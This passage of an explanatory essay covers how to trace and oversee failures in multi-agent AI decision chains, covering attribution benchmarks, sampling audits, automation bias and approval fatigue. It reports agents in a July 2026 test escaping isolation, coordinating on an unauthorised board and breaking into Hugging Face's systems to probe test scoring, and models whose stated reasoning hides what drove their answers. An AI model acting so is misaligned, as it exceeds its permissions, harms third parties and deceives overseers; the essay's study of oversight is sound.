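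The operators have cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million, partly by keeping less data. In March 2026 the SEC allowed them to delete all data older than three years and to stop producing some of the interim links between the stages of an order unless a regulator asks for them. Firms also no longer report information that identifies individual customers. A benefit office would have to consider the same concessions to storage and privacy, some of which affect the links between steps that an investigator of a chain most needs.

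Control of the CAT is also in dispute. A court threw out its funding arrangement in July 2025, and Katten's *Letting The CAT In* (2026) reports that the SEC found it difficult to administer a system owned by 29 exchanges and other market bodies. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the system and pay its own costs of running it with money from Congress. Firms would continue to report substantially the same information. The proposal is open for comment until 60 days after official publication.

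The CAT would speed up the share-trading part of another such investigation, but it doesn't cover futures. The orders that mattered most in 2010, the large sale and the London trader's orders, were all in futures.

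## Finding out which agent and which step caused the result

*Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step that caused a chain to fail. In the example claim, anyone can see what went wrong by comparing the doctor's letter with B's summary. An investigator usually starts with much less, often just a bad result and a log of a hundred steps or more.

Much of the research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that one agent made at step t, correct it, and call the resulting run τ′. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

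Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

which means that correcting it turns the failure into a success. A run can contain several decisive errors, and the earliest then counts as the cause. In the example claim, that is B's summary. If B had copied the doctor's sentence, C would have had the right evidence and the office would presumably not have refused.

### Four ways to search a trace

Zhang and colleagues also built a test called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the agent and the step at fault in each run. The researchers then tried three ways of having GPT-4o, a language model, look for that agent and step in the logs.

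The method that uses the least compute is to give a language model the whole log at once and ask which agent and which step caused the result. The model can connect what the different agents did, but it tends to miss details in a long log.

The model can also check the steps in order from the beginning and stop at the first one it judges to be a mistake. This keeps its attention on one step at a time, but it must judge each step before seeing what came of it, and a single false alarm ends the search.

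In a binary search, the model first decides whether the mistake is in the first or the second half of the log. It then gets only that half and decides again, until one step is left. A log of 128 steps takes seven decisions, but if the first is wrong, the model can no longer find the step with the mistake.

Reading the whole log identified the right agent most often, in 53.5% of runs, but it found the right step in only about 9%. Going step by step found the right step most often, in 14.2% of runs, while picking a step at random would have been right about 12% of the time. The paper's summary attributes the 53.5% and 14.2% figures to "the best method", but they come from different methods.

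The fourth way is to re-run the chain with one step changed. The benefit office could replace B's summary with the doctor's own sentence, restart the chain at C, and see whether A still proposes a refusal. This method comes closest to the definition because it tests the correction directly. The office has to run it on a copy of the system so that no real letter goes out.

One re-run proves little, because the agents' outputs are partly random, so the chain might have approved the claim by chance. The office would have to restart the chain at C perhaps 20 times with B's summary and 20 times with the doctor's sentence. If A proposed 18 refusals in the first set and two in the second (invented figures), the summary would clearly have made the difference.

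### What full traces and re-running add

The logs in Who&When contain each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this makes at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. They built another test, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. It includes the full inputs, a description of each system, and a working copy that can be re-run.

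The table gives the results for GPT-4o with tools for looking through the trace. The model also knew the correct result of the task.

| What the model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace and re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Trace without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Trace without inputs or system description | 54% | 17% |

Recorded inputs matter most for finding the step that caused a result. A strange output may come from bad reasoning or from good reasoning about bad inputs, and an investigator can tell which only by looking at what the agent received. An office that keeps OpenTelemetry's default settings, which don't record inputs, will probably get results closer to those in the last two rows.

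Re-running added only three percentage points, perhaps because the test was limited. The model named up to three suspect steps. For each one, the researchers changed the input so that the agent would avoid the suspected mistake, then watched the next three steps. They did not run the task to the end, because many runs had deeper faults and might have failed even after a correction. The method can therefore show that a step caused problems in the next few steps, but not that correcting it would have made the run succeed, which is what the definition requires.

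Accuracy at identifying the step that caused the result fell to 26.1% with the full trace and 27.6% with re-runs when there was no correct result to compare against. A benefit office often has no correct result either, since it may not know whether a refusal was wrong until it has investigated.

### Newer methods and newer models

Several papers from October 2026 report much better results on Who&When. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) start from the visible failure and trace back to the earlier steps that supplied its information. They then work forward, noting where an error entered, where it was passed on and where an agent corrected it. This leaves at most four candidates. Without re-running anything, a language model judges for each candidate whether a small repair would have prevented the failure.

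Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, use the internal activity of a small open model as it reads the log to score how unusual each step looks. They pass part of a later step's score back to the earlier steps it drew on. The method learns what failed runs look like without anyone having marked the faulty steps, although the researchers used some marked runs to choose its settings.

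Leading models have also become better at finding the faulty step without any special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several of these models directly for the step.

| Method | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 15% | 9% |
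| Tracing the error with GPT-4o (Liao and colleagues) | 50% | 33% |
| Scores from a small open model (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 46% | 39% |

The results in the last four rows are too close to rank. The percentages Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long runs, so Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.6 Terra by only one long run. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also tested on only half the runs.

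Even the best of these methods picks the wrong step in nearly half of the short runs and about three-fifths of the long ones. A company made to pay for a failure on such evidence would have good reason to object. The methods are more useful for showing a human investigator where to start. When GPT-4o read the whole of a long log, which could have up to 130 steps, its answer was within five steps of the right one in 43% of runs. The methods that Zhang and colleagues tested also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, though they were often wrong about single runs. The benefit office could run such a tool over 500 upheld appeals to learn whether B or C needs fixing first.

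This works only if the tool's errors aren't all biased in the same direction, and there is some reason to fear that they are. An early mistake often looks harmless even though its consequences are easy to spot. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover also failed. A method that scores each step separately tends to attribute the failure to one of these later steps. In one of the three systems in TraceElephant, the model found 52% of the faulty steps that occurred in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third. The other two systems showed no such pattern. If the benefit office's chain behaves like the system that did, a tool would often attribute B's errors to C or A.

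Real logs can also be far longer than those in Who&When, whose short runs have a median length of 2,400 *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 50 failures, with a median length of 286,000 tokens. Models had to say what kind of error came first, rather than name a step. The study found that models settle on a plausible explanation early and leave much of the log unread. After three follow-up prompts to look for evidence it had not yet examined, Claude Opus 4.8 raised its score from 0.47 to 0.61 out of 1. Only asking it to reconsider raised the score to 0.48. With GPT-5.5, both kinds of follow-up helped equally. On short logs, repeated questioning often made models give up a correct answer.

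### What counts as the cause

All these percentages measure agreement with human experts, who were sometimes unsure themselves and didn't always agree with one another. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it, about 27 minutes per run, and marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured agreement between the experts' first labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, and found 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They also say they divided the runs among the experts, so it is unclear how many runs more than one person labelled at that stage. In both projects the experts then discussed their disagreements until they settled on one label, but this doesn't show that the label is the only reasonable one.

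Some of this disagreement would remain even with more careful reading, because the definition of the cause includes a judgement about who should have done what. Who&When defines the cause as the earliest decisive error, whereas TraceElephant excludes an early mistake if a later agent had the job of catching it. Under TraceElephant's definition, if one agent invents a fact and a checker two steps later fails to notice, the checker's step is the cause, because the run could still have been saved until then.

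Suppose that, in the example claim, the office's contract with C's company requires C to query any summary that leaves the medical evidence unclear. "Can work ten hours" is such a summary, and C did not query it.

| Step | What would have been right | When this step counts as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| B writes the summary | Copy the doctor's sentence | Under the first-error rule |
| C assesses the claimant | Ask what "ten hours" means | Under the missed-check rule, if the contract gives C this duty |
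| D checks the proposal | Compare the summary with the letter | Under the missed-check rule, if D has this duty and can see the letter |
| The official approves | Open the file | If the cause is the last chance to prevent the refusal |

B is at fault under the first-error rule and C under the missed-check rule. Both answers fit the same log, and the difference between them depends on a sentence in a contract. The office runs B and an outside company runs C, so each has an interest in which rule an investigator uses. They should agree on one before anything goes wrong.

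The last row follows from a literal reading of TraceElephant's formal definition, which places the failure at the first step after which no possible continuation succeeds. The official could still open the file at any point before approving the refusal, so on that reading the human at the end is nearly always the cause. This seems a poor way to find faults in a chain, because it would produce the same result however badly B and C performed.

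The definitions also differ on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps would be correct too, while Liao and colleagues let the run continue from the corrected step. The difference matters if, besides B's bad summary, C has a fault that makes it find almost everyone fit for work. Correcting only B would not prevent the refusal, because C would still find the claimant fit, and neither would correcting only C, because it would still be working from a wrong summary. If the run continues from the corrected step, neither error is decisive and the refusal has no cause. If the later steps are assumed to be correct, B is the cause and C's fault is never considered.

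Other researchers allow for more than one faulty agent or step. *DCFA* (2026) distinguishes the decisive error from two other possible targets, the mistake that sets off further ones and the complete list of errors. In *ASCon* (2026), the correct answer for a run can include several agents, each with its own faulty steps and kinds of failure. Deciding which errors to list still takes judgement. For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), the experts who labelled the failures decided that an agent's first unsuccessful search was acceptable but that every repetition of it contributed to the failure. The paper says that the labels reflect the experts' "best judgment".

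A list would suit the benefit office better, because the claimant's appeal raises the question of who could have prevented the refusal. The list would include B, C, whoever kept the letter from D, and perhaps the official. The earliest decisive error is a sensible answer for engineers who can repair only one thing and want to know where to start.

### When the logs are missing

Sometimes the final text is all that remains, for instance because somebody copied it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes *implicit execution tracing*, the method mentioned earlier that hides a signature in the wording. Each agent has a secret key that makes some words slightly more likely whenever the agent chooses its next word. Readers don't notice this, but an auditor who holds all the keys can test which one best fits each passage.

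In their tests, the signatures identified the right agent for more than four-fifths of the text, while language models guessing without them did so for less than a third. The researchers then removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and tried to find the agent at fault. Ordinary methods found it in at most 4% of runs without the names and in 22% to 24% with the names recovered from the signatures, compared with 33% to 54% with the complete logs. Accuracy in finding the step at fault improved by only one to four percentage points.

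The method does not recover which agents communicated with one another. Heavy rewriting also gradually erases the signature, which is a serious limitation in a chain that summarises. If only the refusal letter survived, the auditor would learn only that E wrote it, which was already known. B's contribution shrank to four words, far too few for a statistical test, and other agents have since reworded it. The method also requires every company in the chain to take part, and it does not protect against a company that deliberately removes or forges signatures.

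### Whether stated reasons explain what an agent did

Many agents write out their reasoning before they answer, and the trace often includes this text. The text may not show what actually caused the answer, even when it seems to, as it would if C wrote "the summary says ten hours, so the claimant is fit for part-time work".

Such text is better evidence than an explanation an investigator asks for afterwards, because it existed before the answer and may have influenced it. But even fluent reasoning can omit the reason that decided the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old by now, so the percentages may not hold for current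 ones. The comments from Threads described earlier are a similar case, since they influenced the agents' judgements but hardly ever appeared in their messages.

The same doubt applies to a model that investigates a failure. Zheng and colleagues compared models' answers with their internal activity by training a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier, to identify the faulty step from a model's activations as it processed the log. For one small model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 48% of short runs, while the model's answers were right in at most 14%. They conclude that models' activations contain more information about the failure than their answers do. They raised the accuracy of Qwen 7B's answers to 30% by strengthening the link between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the faulty step and those that produce the answer.

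It may be too strong to say that the model "knows" which step was faulty, because the probe was trained on runs in which experts had already marked that step, and the model was not. The probe could have learned patterns in the test, such as where in a run the marked steps tend to fall. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in a model's last layer the faulty step looks much like the steps around it, so the information is at least not easy to see. The improved answers are better evidence than the probe, although the researchers also used marked runs to decide which parts of the model to connect.

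An office can test an agent's stated reason by changing the agent's input. If C's output gives the ten hours as the reason for finding the claimant fit, the office can change "ten" to "two" in B's summary and run C again several times. If the assessment stays the same, the ten hours probably did not decide it. If the assessment changes, that supports the stated reason, though something else may also have mattered. To run this test, the office needs the exact input that C received and a version of C that still runs.

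### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigation that followed involved failure attribution on a much larger scale than in any benchmark.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had likely carried it out. OpenAI, the AI evaluation group METR and the safety research group Redwood published reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended.

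METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Raj and colleagues write that investigators had to go through the record repeatedly, and that each pass turned up evidence that earlier ones had missed. This matches their own experiments with long logs, though their account of the incident relies on the published reports.

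The investigators could establish roughly how many agents took part and what they sent one another, but the agents' aim is less certain. METR judged that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR was right to be cautious, because the agents' reasoning, like any stated reason, can be incomplete. The messages are stronger evidence of what caused the attack. If one agent proposed a target and others then attacked it, the message helped to cause the attack, whether or not it gave the sender's real reason.

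Under the definition, no single agent and step caused this attack. If one of the 700 agents had behaved correctly, the others would probably have carried out the break-in anyway. An investigator might find an early message that set off the attack, but to call it the cause, they would have to argue that no other agent would have written something similar. It is more useful to ask which conditions let hundreds of agents cooperate when the test was supposed to keep them apart. The people who set up the test were responsible for those conditions.

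Tracing a result also depends on somebody noticing that something went wrong. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A claimant who receives a refusal letter is less likely than Hugging Face to notice a problem, because the letter looks like any other and doesn't mention B. Nobody will open the trace unless the claimant appeals or the office checks some of its decisions without being asked.

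## Defending a process by testing samples of its output

An office that checks a random sample of its decisions, without being asked, can estimate how often all its decisions are wrong. If 2% of the sample are wrong, then probably about 2% of all the decisions are. The office can then defend its chain by showing that the process seldom goes wrong, instead of by reconstructing each decision.

The longest court record of such a defence comes from the machine review of documents in litigation. During *discovery* in a US civil case, each side must hand over the documents that the other side's requests cover. A company may have millions of emails, so lawyers let software decide which ones anybody will read, a practice called *technology-assisted review*. The software therefore controls information, because the other side never sees a document that the software wrongly discards.

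### From the discarded documents to an estimate

With older software, a lawyer who knows the case marks a few thousand documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the program learns to predict those marks. A language model instead follows written instructions like those a junior lawyer would get. Either kind of software then sorts the whole collection, and a lawyer reads a random sample of the documents it discarded.

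The aim is to estimate *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. *Precision* is the share of the selected documents that are relevant. Suppose the software selects 10,000 documents out of 100,000, and 8,000 of them are relevant, so precision is 80%. A sample of 1,500 from the 90,000 discarded documents contains 15 relevant ones, or 1%. If that share holds for all 90,000, the software missed 900, and

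recall = 8,000 / (8,000 + 900) ≈ 90%.

Another sample might have contained 10 or 20 relevant documents. Statisticians therefore report a 95% interval, calculated so that about 95 of 100 repeated samples would give a range containing the true value. Here the interval runs from about 500 to 1,480 missed documents, which puts recall between 84% and 94%.

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn against reading the 1% as a recall of 99%, because the 1% is a share of the discarded documents and recall is a share of the relevant ones. In their example, a million documents include 100,000 relevant ones, and the software discards 900,000 documents, of which 5% are relevant. The software has therefore missed 45,000 relevant documents, and recall is only 55%. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, though this doesn't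 affect the arithmetic.

The estimate also depends on the lawyer who reads the sample, and careless reading makes the software look better. If that lawyer overlooks five of the 15 relevant documents, estimated recall rises from 90% to 93%.

### How courts came to accept it

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, Peck (2012) became the first judge to approve such software. The sex discrimination case involved about three million emails. The two sides agreed that the employer could use the software but disagreed about how. Under the plan Peck accepted, the employer's lawyers would train it in seven rounds, reading at least 500 documents in each, and then read a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents. The women suing would see everything the lawyers had read, apart from legally privileged documents.

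Peck had written earlier that he might be less interested in the science inside the "black box" than in whether it found the right documents. He refused to decide in advance how many relevant documents the final sample could contain, because that depended on which documents they were. A single highly important document might require retraining the software, while several that added nothing to the case might not matter.

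He argued mainly that the alternatives were no better. He cited research in which human reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. He also cited a 1985 experiment in which experienced searchers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found 20% on average. K&L Gates' *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports that a more senior judge upheld his orders that April.

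By 2015, when Peck ruled in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, courts were coming to treat machine review as routine. Ahmadia and colleagues cite the case for the principle that the parties must design their process, including its quality control, in proportion to what is at stake. A later order in the case set out how to test whether each side had handed over enough documents.

In the most detailed test, Gilbert (2018) ordered samples from three groups of documents in an antitrust case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*. The sample sizes below come from his order, and the other numbers are invented.

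| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 8,000 | 500 | 475 | 7,600 found |
| Rejected by a human reader | 2,000 | 500 | 25 | 100 wrongly rejected |
| Discarded by the software, unread | 90,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 900 missed |

Recall is 7,600 / (7,600 + 100 + 900), or about 88%. The sample includes the second group because people also reject relevant documents. A lawyer who knew the case had to read all 3,000 sampled documents in one batch, without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had classified it. The opponent then received the results and copies of the relevant documents that the review had missed.

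Gilbert's order describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one. The nature of the missed documents also matters, as it does in Peck's ruling.

### Generative AI in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) stated that no authority had yet declared it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are relevant. At a mock hearing in March, the judge accepted a review done this way because of its recall and precision. Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, called the reliance on those numbers "precisely the problem".

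A real ruling followed on 30 June in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, which ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes. LinkedIn used search terms to narrow its files to 204,444 documents, and a language model made the final decision on each. People checked samples from each category. LinkedIn's opponents asked for the estimated share of discarded documents that were relevant, the error rate and the number of human checkers. Judge Laurel Beeler refused because she considered the request "discovery on discovery", which requires evidence of a specific deficiency, and the number of documents alone was not enough evidence.

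DLA Piper (2026), in an analysis that Peck co-wrote after leaving the bench, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, point out that the court never said it approved the use of AI. It didn't need to, because nobody had challenged the model's role. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts, so it is weak support for the claim that generative AI has passed a legal test.

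It also weakens the link between sampling and accountability. In 2012, Peck found the software easier to approve because the other side could see so much. LinkedIn's opponents couldn't see the test results, so they will find it hard to show that anything is missing. ComplexDiscovery notes that only the party handing over the documents has the data to measure what its review missed. An opponent who wants the test results should negotiate for them beforehand. ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) mentions another case, *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the two sides agreed on rules that treat generative AI as a separate category.

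A British tribunal was more cautious in *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025, neither requiring nor prohibiting AI-assisted review, according to ComplexDiscovery. It found the technology acceptable for assisting human reviewers under rigorous checks, but doubted that language models could handle such a complex case.

The Sedona Conference, a US legal institute whose guidance on discovery has influenced judges including Peck, does not seem to have taken a joint position on generative AI review. Its journal published an article in 2024 that treats a language model as one more engine in the same tested process, but the article represents only its three authors' views. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) adopts that view and welcomes *Schulte* as consistent with it. A Sedona working group was still discussing the subject in April 2026, in a session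 announced in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Generative AI in Discovery* (2026).

The "one more engine" view fits sorting documents better than summarising them. Morgan Lewis' *Ground Truth* (2026) reports that practitioners still use the established tests for sorting, but rely on lawyers' professional duties for outputs that involve interpretation. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026), a study of Relativity's tool, found 89% recall and 85% precision on relevance, but more mixed results when the tool had to say which issues a document concerned.

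### A sample of 300 claims

At the fictional benefit office, B's summaries are interpretations, and no formula for recall can show whether one is faithful. But the chain ends in a decision to pay or refuse, which the office can sample. Suppose experienced caseworkers re-decide 300 randomly chosen claims from the original files and find that the chain got six wrong. That is an error rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%.

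This helps to settle how good the checking agent D is. If D leaves 175 errors in 10,000 claims, the error rate is 1.75%, well inside the interval. If D leaves 524, the rate is 5.24%, and a sample of 300 would contain six errors or fewer only about once in 250 attempts. So, without opening any traces, the office has good evidence that D does not leave as many as 524 errors.

It can't yet rule out everything in between. If D never saw the doctor's letter, it might leave about 415 wrong decisions, or 4.2%, which is just inside the interval. With 24 errors in 1,200 claims, the interval would narrow to about 1.3% to 3.0%, which excludes 4.2%. Reading those 1,200 claims would take 600 hours at half an hour per file.

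The office can't rely on appeals as its sample, because many people who were wrongly refused never appeal, and hardly anyone appeals against a payment. Even a random sample of all claims can mislead. Suppose the office pays 7,000 claims and refuses 3,000, and that 50 of the payments and 150 of the refusals are wrong. The error rate is 2% overall but 5% among refusals. Only about 90 of the 300 sampled claims would be refusals, so the office should sample refusals separately, as Gilbert did with documents that the software discarded.

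In the same example, 6,950 of the 7,100 people entitled to the benefit get it. That is a recall of 98%, far above the 70% to 80% that Gilbert's order describes as consistent with an adequate review. High recall is less reassuring for benefits than for lawsuits, though. A lawsuit can often proceed without a quarter of the relevant emails because many of them repeat one another, but payments to other people don't help a sick person who is wrongly refused. Peck's comparison with the alternatives applies better to benefits. The office could have caseworkers re-decide a sample of claims from before it used AI and see whether the chain makes fewer mistakes than its staff did.

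### Where a good average falls short

All of this assumes that the caseworkers know the right answer. Like a checking agent, they have to work from the doctor's letter and reach their own answer before they see the chain's. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that readers then see the original classification and recheck the cases where they disagree with it. Readers may change their answers but must log every change. For claims on which two careful caseworkers still disagree, the error rate partly measures how unsure the office is about its own rules.

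Small samples also miss rare errors, including grave ones. Suppose the chain refuses ten dying people among 10,000 claimants. A sample of 300 claims will include none of them about 74% of the time. When a sample contains no errors of a particular kind, a rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at 3 divided by the sample size. For 300 claims that is 1%, so the office could rule out more than about 100 such refusals among the 10,000 claims, but it could not rule out ten. The office would do better to search for these cases directly, for instance by having a person read every refusal where the file mentions a terminal illness.

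Test results also go out of date. Ahmadia and colleagues advise considering a new test when the instructions, the model or the kind of documents change. There are more chances for such changes in a chain of five agents than in a single program, especially when an outside company runs one of the agents. The office can keep the 300 files whose right answers it now knows and run each new version on them, which takes little work. But if its engineers adjust the instructions until those 300 come out right, the files are no longer useful as a test, and the caseworkers have to judge new ones.

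The claimant in the example gains little from a low average error rate. A rate of 2% gives the office a reason to keep using the chain, but it doesn't explain the decision that this person can work. Whether the law entitles them to an explanation is a separate matter. If about 200 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, the office can correct the six that the sample identified, but it doesn't know which claims make up the other 194 or so.

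## What a human approver can and cannot check

In the example claim, the official is the last person who could stop a wrong refusal before the letter goes out. For the approval to count as a review, the official must see the evidence, have time to read it, be competent to judge it, and be able to withhold approval without penalty. If any of these conditions is missing, the official has in practice left the decision to the chain, regardless of the office's procedure.

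### Two minutes per decision

The first condition already fails, because the official's screen doesn't show the file. Suppose the office fixes this. The official works 420 minutes a day and receives 200 proposed decisions, which leaves 2.1 minutes for each. If reading a file takes 20 minutes, the official can read 21 files and has no time at all for the other 179. (These figures are invented, like the claim.)

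In two minutes, an approver can read a one-page letter that someone has already picked out of the file, but can't find out whether another page contradicts it. Reading all 200 files would take 4,000 minutes, a full day's work for nearly ten officials. The chain would then save the office very little, because a caseworker who has read the whole file could usually decide the claim without the chain.

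### Following the machine and overriding it

Even an approver with the file and enough time may accept a machine's advice without checking it properly, a tendency known as *automation bias*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those who got the faulty advice reasoned significantly worse. A newsletter by Patel gives the average scores as 73.3% with faulty advice and 84.9% with error-free advice.

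These physicians had the evidence, the training and complete freedom to reject the advice. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show that they would have done better with no AI.

In a much larger study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources in Italy and Germany each chose 12 times between two applicants for a loan or a job (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Some had no AI, some got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some got them from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

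The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, their choices had been somewhat biased against men. The fair AI removed this bias, while the discriminatory AI turned it into a bias against women and also produced one against Italians.

But the professionals didn't follow either AI closely. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by the same group, reports that when the AI clearly favoured an applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers therefore call this *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred.

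An official who often overrules the chain isn't necessarily a good check on it, because the overruled proposals may be the correct ones. In another hiring experiment, described in TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, participants instead followed biased advice up to 90% of the time. Even those who rated the AI as poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions. The results from two hiring and lending experiments were 55% and up to 90%, so the benefit office can't assume any particular figure for its own staff.

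The Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. An official who is formally free to reject proposals may still never do so, particularly if each rejection requires a written justification and lengthens the queue.

### Errors that nothing points to

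The official's position most resembles that of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions, much as D's check covers only whether the proposal fits the summary.

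The participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Asking the official whether they are sure would therefore be a poor safeguard.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so this doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped them catch the others. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. If the same holds for benefit claims, the office should choose approvers who know the medical rules, since training them to use the agents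 won't make up for not knowing those rules.

### Approval fatigue

South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", also called *approval fatigue*, in which people stop examining frequent requests. The best data come from coding agents, because they ask for permission before running a command and the software records each answer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of such requests. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. If 98% of the benefit office's proposals are correct, a perfect official would approve 98% of them. Even so, people often cite such figures as proof. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, one practitioner calls a 99% approval rate a probable rubber stamp, and another calls an override rate near zero a red flag.

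Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

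These results deserve some caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing manual approval with auto mode. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who clicked through fastest may also have seen the most requests, which could explain the decline over a session.

The overlap between the two checks matters most when a human approves what a machine has already checked. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers' approval would have added almost nothing, as happens when a second AI makes the same mistakes as the first.

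People do better in other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve an agent's actions one by one refused 60% of those that went beyond the task. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They may pay more attention when deciding what to do than how to do it, though they may also reject a plan because they have a new idea.

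*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study, found that users increasingly let Claude Code run without manual approval as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a private summary of the study, that share rises above 40% after about 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%.

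Experienced users may therefore be switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, which could be a sensible way to supervise. The study adds that manual approval is the default setting, so some users may just have changed it to suit their preferences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make such decisions, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

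Sometimes an approval request leaves out what the approver needs to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a set-up script also approves whatever code is in the script. Similarly, an official who approves a proposal also approves B's reading of a letter that isn't on the screen.

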